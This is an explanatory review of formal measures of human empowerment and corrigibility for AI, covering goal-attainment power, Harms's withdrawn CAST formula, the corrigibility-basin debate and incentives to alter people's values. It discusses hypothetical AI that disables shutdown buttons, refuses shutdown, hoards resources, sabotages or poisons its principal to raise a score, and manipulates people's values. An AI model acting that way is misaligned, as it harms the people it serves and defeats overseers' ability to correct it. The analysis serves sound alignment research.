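| Each lights its own lamp, but no lamp 10% of the time | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Both light the same lamp | 0 | 0 |
| Both light one of two lamps at random | 0 | −1 |

In the coin-toss case there are four outcomes. An observer who sees the outcome can always tell which button the person pressed, so capacity is one bit. But a person who wants a particular outcome gets it only half the time. The value of I is log₂(4 × ½²) = log₂ 1 = 0, the same as if only one outcome were possible.

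The kind of misfire greatly changes channel capacity but barely changes I, because the person who wants a given lamp gets it 90% of the time in both cases.

Unlike channel capacity, the quantity I also depends on whether the user knows what the buttons do. If each button always lights the wrong lamp and the user in the behaviour model hasn't noticed, that user presses the wrong button every time, so neither lamp adds anything to the sum.

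The value in the last row is negative because these comparisons leave out the present state. In the full definition, every state belongs to at least one possible goal, so the person has always reached at least one goal and the value of I can't fall below zero.

Heitzig and Potham prove a general relation between the measures for this kind of single choice. If ζ = 1, I is at least as large as channel capacity. For larger ζ, the theorem gives

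I ≥ max over p(a) of [ mutual information − (ζ − 1) · H(S′|A) ]

where H(S′|A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. In the coin-toss case the right-hand side is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which matches I exactly. The coin tosses also show that for ζ above 1 the theorem does not put I above capacity itself. Even for ζ = 1, an assistant that raises channel capacity only raises a minimum for goal-attainment power. The relation fails once people make mistakes, because channel capacity ignores their mistakes and I does not.

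### From one person to everyone, now and later

P combines people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have little. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = 2. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, the total is still 6 bits, but P falls to 0.91. The axioms behind this form treat people alike and include an aversion to inequality, but the designer chooses its strength, ξ. They also require that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged. As a result, adding anyone with finite power lowers P, even if nobody else loses power. For example, P is 3 for one person with 3 bits, but 2 for two people with 3 bits each. The authors expect questions of population ethics to arise in large settings, and this would be one of them.

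L is easiest to understand for one person with ξ, η and ρ all set to 1. Each moment then adds a penalty equal to one divided by Σ C^ζ, the effective number of goals the person can reach, and the assistant tries to keep the discounted total of these penalties low. Going from one effective goal to two reduces the penalty by 0.5 per moment, while going from 100 to 101 reduces it by only about 0.0001. The assistant therefore has much more reason to prevent severe losses of power than to add options for someone who already has many.

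For both time and uncertainty, the axioms allow three families of formulas: plain sums or averages, formulas that reward variation, and formulas that penalize it. Heitzig and Potham made the value judgement that the assistant should keep power steady and reduce risk, so they chose formulas that penalize variation in both cases. They set ρ = 1 partly for convenience, because it lets the assistant compute L step by step.

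They also had to choose whether to combine power across people first or over each person's lifetime first. They started with people, again mostly for practical reasons. This gives a figure for everyone's power at each moment, which developers can turn into an ordinary reward for reinforcement learning.

The assistant then uses soft maximization. It picks higher-scoring actions more often but doesn't always pick the highest, in case the model is wrong or the formula leaves something out.

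### How many options to offer

An assistant that maximizes channel capacity should offer as many working options as it can. People's mistakes limit goal-attainment power.

Suppose the assistant offers k options, each of which achieves a different goal. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so each option attracts them in proportion to e raised to β times its value. The option they want has value 1 and the others have value 0, so their chance of picking the right one is

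C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

There are k such goals. Their power is therefore

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1)

The first term rises as the menu grows and the last term reduces the total. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and solving for k gives

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options. Nearby and distant menu sizes compare as follows:

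| Options offered | Chance of picking the wanted one | I (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

The paper presents this as a reason to think the assistant won't overwhelm people. The table makes that less reassuring, since someone with the "best" menu picks the wrong option almost half the time. At ζ = 2, whatever the value of β, the formula recommends a menu so long that even a very careful person succeeds only slightly more than half the time. A higher ζ helps. At ζ = 5, the best menu has about five options and the person succeeds 83% of the time, but the argument from symmetry no longer supports that setting.

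The result also assumes that a person is equally likely to choose any of the extra options by mistake. People may be able to handle far more options if they can search or sort the menu, and fewer if the options are near-duplicates.

### Why an assistant would bind itself

Goal-attainment power also gives the assistant a reason to tell people what it will do and to make that binding. In the 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham work through a case with two buttons. The person wants the assistant to do either task A or task B, and the assistant doesn't know which. It has three kinds of move:

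- It can simply do one of the tasks. One goal is then certain and the other impossible, so I = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- It can privately plan to do A when the person presses one button and B when they press the other. The person doesn't know which is which and has to guess, so each goal has a 50% chance. With ζ = 2, I = log₂(2 × ½²) = −1 bit.
- It can commit openly to what each button does. If the person then presses the right one 95% of the time, I is about 0.86 bits.

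Committing is better than doing a task outright if the person uses the buttons correctly more than about 71% of the time. Planning in private is the worst option, even though the assistant would respond to the buttons just as reliably.

Maximizing channel capacity gives an assistant no incentive to tell the person what each button does. Two buttons with consistent effects carry 1 bit even if the person doesn't know which button has which effect. Salge and Polani's transfer empowerment has the same weakness. Goal-attainment power avoids it because the person's success in reaching a goal depends on knowing what each button does.

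To produce the incentive in general, the 2025 model assumes that people expect the worst action the assistant hasn't ruled out. The paper states that this assumption was chosen for the incentive it creates, not because people think this way. The 2026 version assumes only that people give some probability to every action the assistant hasn't ruled out.

Heitzig and Potham use that assumption to prove that a fully maximizing assistant has no better option than committing at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway. The commitment doesn't change the assistant's behaviour, but it makes the person's expectations correct. The person can therefore do at least as well for every goal, and every later layer rises when C rises. The theorem covers one perfectly rational person whose goals don't depend on whether the assistant commits.

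It also assumes that the assistant can communicate its whole policy, which is unrealistic for anything complicated. The paper therefore considers an assistant with a few buttons, each of which it can label with one policy. The assistant should choose the set of policies that best covers the person's possible goals. The paper suggests a method that starts from a few random goals and finds the best policy for each. It then assigns every other goal to the policy that serves it best, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

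Something similar happens when the assistant drives a car. If most people expect others to keep right, the assistant's model predicts that they will keep right, so the assistant keeps right too, to avoid collisions that would reduce people's power. If it meets a single driver with no settled habit, it gains by committing to one side, and either side will do.

The same formulas predict that the assistant will also do things users may like less, such as asking for confirmation, refusing to supply the means of self-harm, resisting being destroyed and, in some situations, misleading people about what others will do.

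### One simulated test

Most of these results come from small models solved on paper. The 2025 paper also reports one experiment, in a grid world with a robot and one simulated person. A locked door blocked the person's way, and only the robot could open it. Every open cell counted as a possible goal, and the robot never learned which one the person wanted. The settings were ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1, with both discount factors at 0.99.

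In the first phase of training, the program learned how a person would move towards each possible goal. In the second, it kept that behaviour fixed while the robot learned to raise the person's power. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

This shows that the calculation can produce a sensible sequence of steps from the measure alone. It is a much weaker test than those in the previous section, because it had no other assistant for comparison and no human participant. The simulated person used in training also behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted, so the experiment can't show what happens when that model is wrong.

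The calculation may be harder in larger worlds. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham expected the first phase to converge reliably but were less sure about the second. They also found that a model in which people can return to earlier states may have several solutions. In a two-state example, the same assumptions are consistent with a person choosing the better action 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. Someone who expects little from the better action rarely takes it again, which makes the low expectation correct. The assistant's estimate of that person's power therefore depends on which solution the program finds. The 2026 paper avoids the problem by taking the behaviour model as given and assuming that no state recurs.

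It also promises a companion paper with faster methods of estimation and empirical tests. None seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

### What the assistant has to know

An assistant built this way does not have to learn what a particular person wants, but it needs a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a set of possible goals, and a model of how people with each goal behave. Heitzig and Potham take all three as given.

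The score is based on a count of goals, so it depends on which goals are in the set. If a designer lists fifty versions of watching a film and one version of leaving the house, the assistant gains far more from opening the film library than from unlocking the front door. The 2026 paper acknowledges this kind of distortion and suggests treating every state in the world model as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the 2025 paper had rejected a similar idea, partly because the results would change when someone made the world model more detailed. Splitting one state into fifty would have much the same effect as listing fifty versions of watching a film.

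Another suggestion is to weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it and update those weights based on what the person does. The faster the assistant updates, the more it resembles one that infers goals, with the weaknesses this approach was supposed to avoid. A further suggestion is to keep a conventional goal-inferring assistant but forbid actions that would let people's long-term power fall below its present level.

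The world model has to represent endings carefully, because in the version of L where each moment adds a penalty, the penalties stop when the model reaches a final state. Suppose γᵣ = 0.99 and a person can effectively reach 50 goals at every moment of a very long future. The penalties add up to 100 × 1/50 = 2. A future that ends at once, in a state that satisfies only one goal, has a penalty of 1, so it scores better. The paper's examples avoid this because a coma or a destroyed robot lasts forever and keeps adding penalties, but a learned world model might not represent every catastrophe that way.

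Heitzig and Potham warn that training the world model, deciding how detailed it should be and choosing the goals could all produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, leading to wishful thinking, especially about human behaviour. They call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach. In the abstract of a talk on the 2025 paper, Heitzig says that full maximization would guarantee that humanity isn't disempowered, but only relative to the world model and this definition of power.

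Under the menu formula, overestimating β could lead the assistant to offer far too many options and overstate the person's power. The 2025 supplement suggests a β of about 3 for people who make mistakes 5% of the time and about 7 for people who make them 0.1% of the time. Suppose the true value is 3 but the assistant's model uses 7. With ζ = 2, the assistant would offer about 1,096 options instead of the 19 it would offer with the correct β. Its model would predict that the person finds the option they want half the time and has 8.1 bits of power over the menu. The person would actually find it less than 2% of the time and have −1.5 bits.

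## Corrigibility defined as empowering the principal

Goal-attainment power covers anything a person might want to do. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants an AI to protect a narrower power, the principal's ability to correct the AI itself. Under his proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), this would be the AI's only goal. He set it out in June 2024 in *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), the introduction to a series of essays, and wrote a research agenda for it with Ram Potham in 2025. The series includes a formula for corrigibility. In November 2025, Harms reported that a powerful AI could maximize the formula by ruining the world, and he withdrew it.

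### What the definition requires

Harms defines a corrigible agent as one that robustly empowers its principal to freely fix flaws in how the agent is built, how it thinks, or what it does, including the consequences of its actions. The agent should also avoid leaving the principal with problems they didn't foresee.

You have power over something, in Harms's sense, when your values shape it through your own actions. You can have power over things you don't care about, because you could have changed them if your values had been different. But if someone else arranges the world to your taste and would have done so whatever you did, you have no power over it.

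The word "freely" rules out an AI that controls the person who is supposed to correct it. A principal with a working off switch still can't use it freely if the AI has talked them out of ever wanting to. Harms treats manipulation as roughly the opposite of empowerment and considers it the hard part of corrigibility. His examples range from handcuffs to true statements that distract someone from what they were thinking about. Manipulation can even leave people better off than their own choice would have.

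"Robustly" means the agent should keep behaving this way when it is damaged or mistaken, or else stop and report the fault. Harms knew of one earlier formalization that defined corrigibility in terms of the principal's power, but it measured general power over the agent's policy rather than the ability to fix flaws.

### Why corrigibility would be the only goal

Researchers have usually imagined giving an AI some useful goal, such as curing cancer, and adding corrigibility as a restriction. The useful goal then conflicts with the restriction because it gives the AI the usual reasons to resist correction. CAST avoids this conflict by making corrigibility the AI's only goal, as Harms explains in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025. An AI that wants its principal to be able to change it has much less reason to resist. Potham and Harms argue that such an AI would preserve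 itself only to remain useful to its principal, and that a shutdown order would override that motive.

The AI would still do useful work, because obeying instructions is part of the goal. In one of the paper's training examples, an agent is told to draw pictures of cats. Having cat pictures doesn't affect anyone's ability to correct the agent, but ignoring the order would reduce it, because the principal corrects the agent partly through verbal orders.

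The drawback of this definition is that a corrigible AI has no values of its own. In another example, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history. Potham and Harms label this incorrigible. They say the same of an agent that is told to throw away all the food in a pantry but instead donates the unexpired cans to a food bank. Harms accepts that this makes corrigible AI very easy to misuse, and says that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, should be corrigible only to wise representatives.

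Potham and Harms also call for technical limits that would block some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Such limits are hard to reconcile with giving the AI a single goal. If the AI itself cares about the limits, it has a second goal, so they would presumably have to be enforced from outside the AI.

### A measure of power that depends on actions

To turn the definition into mathematics, Harms starts with one person's power over one part of the world. The person's values, v, give every possible outcome a score between −100 and 100. The outcome, d, depends on the surroundings, x, which include the AI, and on the person's action, a. It may also depend directly on their values, because an AI could read those from body language. The formula is

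localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

with

- v′ drawn from Q, a fixed distribution over possible values that favours simple ones
- a drawn from P(A | x, v), and d from P(D | x, v′, a)
- a′ drawn from P(A | x, v′), and d′ from P(D | x, v′, a′)

The person acts on their own values in the first term and on the random values v′ in the second. Both terms measure the result by the person's own values, so the difference between them is how much the person gains from acting on those values. In both terms, the person's body language expresses v′.

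That last detail addresses a problem with Harms's first attempt, which compared the person's action with doing nothing. An AI could have scored well on that version by waiting until the person did anything at all and then giving them what their body language showed they wanted, regardless of which action they chose.

His example is a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each other food 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time and each other food 17.75% of the time, so the first term is

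0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5

Someone with random values is equally likely to order any of the three, so the second term is the plain average, (80 + 10 − 50)/3 ≈ 13.3. Alice's local power is about 31. Other servants would give her more or less:

| What happens | First term | Second term | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servants bring her order 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
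| Servants always bring her order | 70.0 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Servants always swap pizza and broccoli | −40.5 | 13.3 | −53.8 |
| Servants ignore orders and serve the favourite they read from body language | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Someone forces her to order pizza, and she gets it | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 |

Channel capacity would be the same in the second and third rows. Local power is negative in the third row because Alice hasn't adapted to the swap. In the fourth row she would eat her favourite food every day but have no power, which is the result Harms wants the measure to give.

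Averaging local power over values drawn from Q gives power(x), which doesn't depend on what Alice happens to want. Harms then compares the AI's policy, π, with the null policy, π₀, under which the AI does nothing:

empowerment(π) = E[power | π] − E[power | π₀]

This quantity differs from the channel capacity that other researchers call empowerment. His formula for corrigibility multiplies it by a similarity factor, which falls if the AI's policy shifts people's values away from what they would have been under the null policy.

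### The shutdown problem

Harms tested the measure on a small problem from the 2015 report that introduced corrigibility in this sense. An AI acts, then a human may press a shutdown button, and then the AI acts again. Suppose the AI gets a point for each paperclip it makes if nobody presses the button, and 100 points for shutting down if somebody does. If it can make thousands of paperclips, it scores more by disabling the button or the human. If paperclips are hard to make, it scores more by pressing the button itself.

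MIRI researchers first tried making both cases worth the same to the AI, so that it would have no reason to influence the button. Harms objects that such an AI also has no reason to repair a broken button. It might still kill everyone, because people can interfere with paperclip production in other ways.

Suppose the AI is almost certain that the human wants it to shut down. Shutting down at once would still lower the score under his own measure, because the AI couldn't respond to anything else the human might ask for, and power averages over all the values in Q, however unlikely they are in this human. The AI does better by keeping the human able to express their wishes and by preparing to carry out many different instructions. When the human orders it to shut down, it obeys, because the order has no effect unless it does. Pressuring the human into one particular choice doesn't raise the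 score, as the last row of Alice's table shows.

This works for one instruction, but Harms found problems when he extended it to a series. If every moment counts equally, an order given on the first day to make paperclips keeps its weight for ever, and no number of later orders can cancel it. The AI might also refuse to shut down, because that would leave the principal without a powerful servant in the future, or hoard resources in case the principal wants them later. Harms suggested giving most of the weight to the present moment, but left the details open.

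Harms warned from the start that the formula was certainly wrong in places and that centring training on it would be a grave mistake. He had more confidence in training an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. Potham and Harms's 2025 agenda was less cautious. Its five groups of training methods included reinforcement learning with a formal corrigibility metric as the reward, for which it cited Harms's 2024 work.

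### How the subtracted term rewards ruin

The formula fails because it subtracts the second term, so an AI can raise its score by making that term as low as possible without lowering the first.

Harms considers an AI that can read people's values before they act and has enough control to bring about any outcome. He also assumes that people's actions reveal their values exactly. If the values the AI reads differ from those an action reveals, it obeys the action. If they match, it makes the world as bad as it can, judged by the widest possible range of values.

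In the first term, the action comes from v and the body language from v′, and these almost always differ, so the AI obeys. In the second term, both come from v′ and therefore always match, so the AI causes the disaster. The formula then subtracts the disaster's very low value.

Suppose Alice's menu has a fourth dish, a poison that everyone values at −100, and she never orders by mistake. Nobody orders the poison, so an obedient AI scores 80 − 13.3 ≈ 67, while the saboteur scores 80 − (−100) = 180. Both figures ignore the rare cases in which v′ equals v. Averaged over all possible values, with each food's value drawn uniformly between −100 and 100, the scores are about 50 for obedience and about 150 for sabotage.

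Sabotage also scores higher if people's actions reveal less about their preferences. Suppose an order shows only which food the person likes best. A random v′ then has the same favourite as Alice a third of the time, and in those cases the AI poisons her even in the first term. This lowers sabotage's score to 120, still well above 67.

In practice, people's actions and body language normally match, because both come from their actual values. Alice would get poison whenever she ordered what she wanted, and would get what she ordered only when she ordered by mistake. Harms expects that an AI following this strategy would make itself incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage, and that it might torture people.

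The AI doesn't know v in the second term, but it can still choose outcomes that are terrible under almost any values. He overlooked these outcomes when he originally reasoned that not knowing v would keep the AI from doing much damage there.

The subtracted term distorts the score even for an AI that sees only people's actions. The score for each person is then the value they place on the outcome minus the average value that everyone in Q would place on it. Suppose a side effect of serving Alice's pizza lowers the outcome's value by 5 points for her but would lower it by 30 for the average possible person. The side effect then raises the score by 25. Harms noticed in 2024 that the formula rewarded outcomes that were bad by other people's values, and wrote that it needed more thought.

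Harms found the larger flaw 17 months after publishing the formula, while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. None of the other researchers who read the work seem to have noticed it, though Harms says that few people checked the mathematics and that, as far as he knows, nobody else at MIRI checked it seriously.

### Two repairs

The simplest repair is to drop the subtracted term and maximize E[v(d)], the average value people get when they act on their own values. The AI then gains nothing from disasters. But Harms worries that when an action doesn't show what the person wants, the AI does best by serving typical or simple values. If most values would have the AI gather power first, it might do that until the person makes themselves clear. It would also have a reason to help people express themselves, but Harms still finds the incentive worrying.

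Harms's other repair keeps the subtraction and adds another set of random values, v*. In the second term, the action still comes from v′, but the body language now expresses v*. Values and actions are then unrelated in both terms, so the AI can't tell the terms apart by checking whether they match. Harms believes this would stop the AI from getting anything useful from reading people's values. He dislikes the extra complexity and the remaining minus sign, and doesn't think the result captures what "power" means.

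With the poison on the menu, the three versions give these scores, again ignoring coincidences:

| Version | AI that obeys | AI that sabotages when values and actions match |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 66.7 | 180 |
| Subtracted term dropped | 80 | 80 |
| Extra random values added | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Both repairs remove the reward for sabotage, but they penalize it only slightly. If ε is the chance that two random draws of values coincide, sabotage lowers the score by 180ε points under the first repair and 66.7ε under the second. A perfect maximizer would still obey, because any penalty is enough to deter it. But there are so many possible value functions that ε could be tiny, and a small error in the AI's estimates could outweigh the penalty. Both formulas give almost no weight to the one case that matters in practice, a person acting on their actual values.

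A reader's review on the *0. CAST* page suggests halving the subtracted term. Even then, sabotage would beat obedience by 130 to 73 in Harms's formula. Halving would work if the first term also let body language match the person's real values, because the saboteur would then score −100 + 50 = −50. But the mismatch was there to keep servants who ignored Alice's orders and read her mind from appearing to give her power, and removing it would bring that problem back.

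Goal-attainment power avoids this problem because a person's score has no subtracted term and depends, for each goal, on what someone with that goal would actually do.

Harms chose not to repair the formula. He now recommends it only as a cautionary tale, and the overview includes a note that it "failed catastrophically". He concludes that he should trust his mathematics less and be extremely careful with any minus sign in front of human values. He still favours corrigibility as the goal. He thinks it is much simpler than human values as a whole, so developers have less to get exactly right, and he still sees a better chance of recovering from a near miss.

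### Whether near misses are recoverable

That last reason goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He argued that an AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wants that idea to improve, so it would help with its own correction. Researchers call the set of nearly right AIs for which this works a basin of attraction, by analogy with a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from any starting point. In the 2024 overview, Harms expected almost-corrigible AIs to help people make them more corrigible, although he also saw reasons they might become less so.

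Jeremy Gillen persuaded him that the picture was misleading. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, which the builders can fix, but surviving the storm depends on knowing how the ocean differs from the lake. The storm stands for the period after an AI system has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims.

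Gillen gives human examples of flaws that would stay hidden until then. People may follow habits that please their teachers and drop them once they examine whether they agree with them. An AI with similar habits could pass every test and later stop being corrigible. Developers may also make a flaw harder to find by training against its symptoms, because this can remove the bad behaviour without removing its cause. An AI that wants to help has much the same difficulty as its developers, since it too has to guess how it will change.

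Harms now agrees with much of this. Gillen also convinced him that a system may behave almost corrigibly even though a fully corrigible one would need a completely different design. Small adjustments would then never make the system fully corrigible, and a large redesign could lose the corrigibility it had. Harms also expects tests to stop revealing problems long before the AI is reliably corrigible, unless researchers have a much better theory of how minds work.

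Alice's kitchen is a small example of the hidden flaws Gillen has in mind. When the menu has only pizza, cake and broccoli, no food is bad under the average of all possible values, so sabotage gains nothing and an AI that maximized the original formula would obey. Developers who tested it there would see only obedience. But once the AI can obtain something everyone hates, the same formula favours poisoning Alice. The formula was nearly right, yet an AI that maximized it would not have helped anyone correct it.

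This doesn't show that AIs trained on examples would behave the same way. Gillen's conclusion that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail" is also much stronger than his evidence supports. He reached it by imagining designs that would pass all available tests and still go wrong, and he acknowledges that this method could overestimate or underestimate the risk. A commenter on his post asks why an AI couldn't notice a change in itself as it happened and report it, since people who lose their religion often do so in stages. Gillen accepts that this could sometimes happen, but expects many changes to be too fast or too messy to catch.

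Defenders of CAST mostly argue that the alternatives are no better. *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* (2026) treats Gillen's argument as a reason to think alignment is hard in general, so it gives developers no reason to choose another goal. If an AI is corrigible only in familiar situations, the post argues, the principal should keep it away from unfamiliar ones until the work is finished. The post also responds to the worry that supervising a superintelligence would be like a preschooler checking an adult's plans. It argues that a preschooler would do even worse at writing rules for the adult or teaching the adult values, and that people can rely on an honest mechanic without following the mechanic's reasoning.

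One commenter replies that CAST was originally said to have a high chance of success, and that calling it the best of several bad options is a much weaker claim. The commenter also expects some errors to stay hidden until the AI's actions are too complex for anyone to correct. The overview's most favourable reviewer makes a similarly modest case that the basin's advantage is weaker and less reliable than the metaphor suggests, but still worth having.

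These replies defend corrigibility as a choice among risky goals and leave Gillen's point about testing largely unanswered. Harms makes no stronger claim for it. He called CAST "extremely dangerous" in the interview with Wiblin and said that slowing AI development would be wiser. The following month, in a public discussion with Gillen, Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he said he was not optimistic.

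Harms said in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. In their agenda, Potham and Harms propose training language models of increasing size, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and checking whether they stay corrigible. These experiments could show whether training on examples produces the intended behaviour at those sizes, but they could easily miss a flaw like the one in the formula, which appears only when an AI can read people's values and has the power to act on them.

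## Incentives to change what the human wants

An AI that can read people's values may also be able to change them. Its incentive to do so depends on how it measures their power. Some measures go up when a person's values change in a particular way. Others are unaffected by the change, so the AI gains nothing directly from causing it but has no reason to avoid it.

### What each measure rewards

Channel capacity is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so what a person wants doesn't affect their score in a given situation, but it does affect which situation they end up in. Suppose someone can enter a room with two working buttons, which gives them a channel capacity of 1 bit, or a room with eight, which gives them 3 bits, and what they want is in the first room. An assistant that adds up their channel capacity over time gains 2 bits per step if it talks them out of wanting it and they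 enter the second room instead. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family with a child, which has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

Effective empowerment rewards some changes even if the person stays where they are. An action can't carry more information about later states than the action's own entropy:

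I(A;S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′) ≤ H(A)

A person who always presses the same one of two buttons therefore scores 0 bits, and nudging them into switching unpredictably can raise the score to 1 bit. Strict alternation would still score 0 bits if the state included the last press, because the next press would then be predictable from the state.

The reward for unsettling someone can be larger than the reward for helping them. Suppose each button lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time, and the person prefers the first lamp and presses its button 90% of the time. Effective empowerment, in bits, is:

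| Person's habit | Faulty panel | Repaired panel |
|---|---|---|
| First button 90% of the time | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Each button half the time | 0.53 | 1 |

Repairing the panel raises the score from 0.21 to 0.47, but making the person indifferent between the lamps without repairing it raises the score to 0.53. If the person always chooses the same lamp, a repair doesn't change the score, and only changing the habit raises it.

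Goal-attainment power gives every goal on its list a fixed weight, so the score doesn't depend on which of them the person has. This changes if the designer updates the weights to match the person's behaviour, as Heitzig and Potham suggest. The assistant could then raise its score by steering the person towards goals that are easy to reach.

Harms found a similar problem while designing his own measure, which subtracts what people would get by acting on randomly drawn values from what they get by acting on their own. The obvious source for both draws is the person's real distribution of values, meaning how likely they are to hold each possible set. Suppose a diner either values pizza at 100 and cake at −100, with probability p, or has the opposite tastes. The kitchen always brings what the diner orders. The diner's average power is then

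100 − 100(2p − 1)²

If the diner is certain to prefer pizza, the random draw always matches their own values and their power is 0. At p = 0.9 it is 36, and at p = 0.5 it is 100. The kitchen is equally obedient in all three cases, so an AI could nearly triple the diner's measured power by reducing the probability that they prefer pizza from 90% to 50%. If the kitchen always brought the wrong dish, measured power would change sign, and the AI would gain by making the diner's tastes more certain.

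### A fixed distribution and a similarity factor

To remove this incentive, Harms used a fixed distribution of values. If the distribution gives the two tastes equal weight, the diner's power is 100 whatever p is, so the AI gains nothing by changing p. He admitted that favouring simple values was somewhat arbitrary, but it matters more that the AI can't alter the distribution.

Fixing the distribution removes the reward for making values random, but it leaves the AI indifferent to what the principal's values are. Harms noted that an AI with this objective would still reshape them completely if that gave the principal more power. For example, it might turn them into someone who gives clearer orders. The similarity factor in his corrigibility formula is there to discourage this:

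corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim( P(V|π), P(V|π₀) )

P(V|π) is the distribution of the principal's actual values if the AI follows policy π, and P(V|π₀) is the distribution under the null policy. The factor is 1 if the two are identical and approaches 0 as they stop overlapping. Harms's example of such a factor is exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

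KL = Σ P(v|π) ln [ P(v|π) / P(v|π₀) ]

If there are only two possible sets of values, the factor sets these prices:

| Values if the AI does nothing | Values under the AI's policy | Factor | Rise in empowerment needed for the change to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 50/50 | 90/10 | 0.69 | 45% |
| 50/50 | 100/0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.17 | 480% |

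In the second row, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37, and exp(−0.37) ≈ 0.69. The AI should make the change if doing so multiplies empowerment by more than 1/0.69 ≈ 1.45.

Undecided people get the least protection. Turning someone from completely undecided to completely certain only halves the score, so the AI still scores higher if the change more than doubles their empowerment. That may be easy for a capable AI, especially if its other options would give the person very little empowerment. Reversing a strong preference lowers the score much more.

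Harms multiplied the two quantities because he didn't know how many units of empowerment to subtract for a given change in values. An earlier sketch subtracted 200 points for any manipulation, but almost every action has some tiny chance of changing someone's values, so the AI would have lost the points whatever it did. With multiplication, small changes lower the score only slightly, but the formula still sets how much added empowerment makes up for a given change in values, as the table shows.

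The product also gives the wrong incentive when empowerment is negative. If a policy leaves the principal 10 points worse off than the null policy and doesn't affect their values, it scores −10. If it also changes their values enough to bring the factor down to 0.1, it scores −1, so harming people and changing their values scores higher than just harming them. A perfect maximizer that could always do nothing would avoid both, because the null policy scores 0. The problem matters if doing nothing isn't possible or if the AI uses soft maximization. Harms's separate formula for manipulation avoids the problem by dividing by the similarity factor, so that changing values always makes the result worse. He didn't apply this fix to the corrigibility score.

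### What the factor forbids

The factor penalizes any difference from the null policy, even one the principal would welcome. Harms gave the example of an AI that discusses the history of philosophy with its principal. If the conversation changes the principal's mind about anything important, the AI's score falls. He added that the AI might brainwash people into unlearning what they had learned from it.

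A reader pointed out that the factor also stops the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others. Suppose that, without the AI's help, a propagandist would move the principal from 50/50 to 90/10. If the AI blocks the propaganda, the principal stays at 50/50, but the factor is 0.60 because the comparison case includes the propaganda. Harms agreed and thought the problem was even worse, because the AI couldn't give the principal general tools, such as a fortress, that they might use to keep manipulators out. In the extreme, the AI might manipulate the principal on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so.

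The null policy also causes problems over long periods, because the owners of an AI that did nothing would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed the principal's values, the real AI scores better by making the same changes. The more likely each AI is to do this, the more likely the imagined replacement is to do it too, which strengthens the incentive.

Harms replied to the reader by proposing to compare values only at the present moment. He imagined an AI that has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance each minute of freezing for that minute. The baseline is then what the principal would value if the AI had just frozen, which is very close to what they value now. Such an AI could build the fortress when asked, even if the principal's values ended up very different from what they would have been without it.

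This deals with the propagandist and the imagined replacement, but slow manipulation then carries almost no penalty. Suppose an AI moves someone from 50/50 to 90/10 in 1,000 equal steps and compares each step only with the moment before. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the step's size, so each factor is above 0.999999, and the product of all 1,000 is still above 0.999. Making the whole change at once gives a factor of 0.69. An AI that cared only about the present would have less reason to start such a project, but Harms also considered giving some weight to nearby moments, which would restore some of that reason.

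Another reader proposed what amounts to an influence budget. A request such as "teach me about philosophy" would permit the AI an ordinary amount of influence on the principal's values. The AI would compare simple ways of carrying out the request and avoid any that would change those values unusually much. It also wouldn't make a special effort to prevent the principal from changing their mind. If it wasn't sure how much influence the principal wanted, it would ask.

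Harms liked the idea but saw a loophole. If a propagandist offered resources to any AI that brainwashed its principal into certain values, the AI could spend its philosophy budget on the brainwashing and use the resources to score better elsewhere. A budget therefore has to restrict how the AI influences people as well as how much. The proposal partly does this by favouring typical ways of carrying out the request, but someone would have to define what is typical.

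### Penalties in a simulated recommender

Before Harms proposed his factor, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a related penalty in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender system chooses what people see in a feed. If it learns to maximize long-term engagement, it can benefit from changing users' tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

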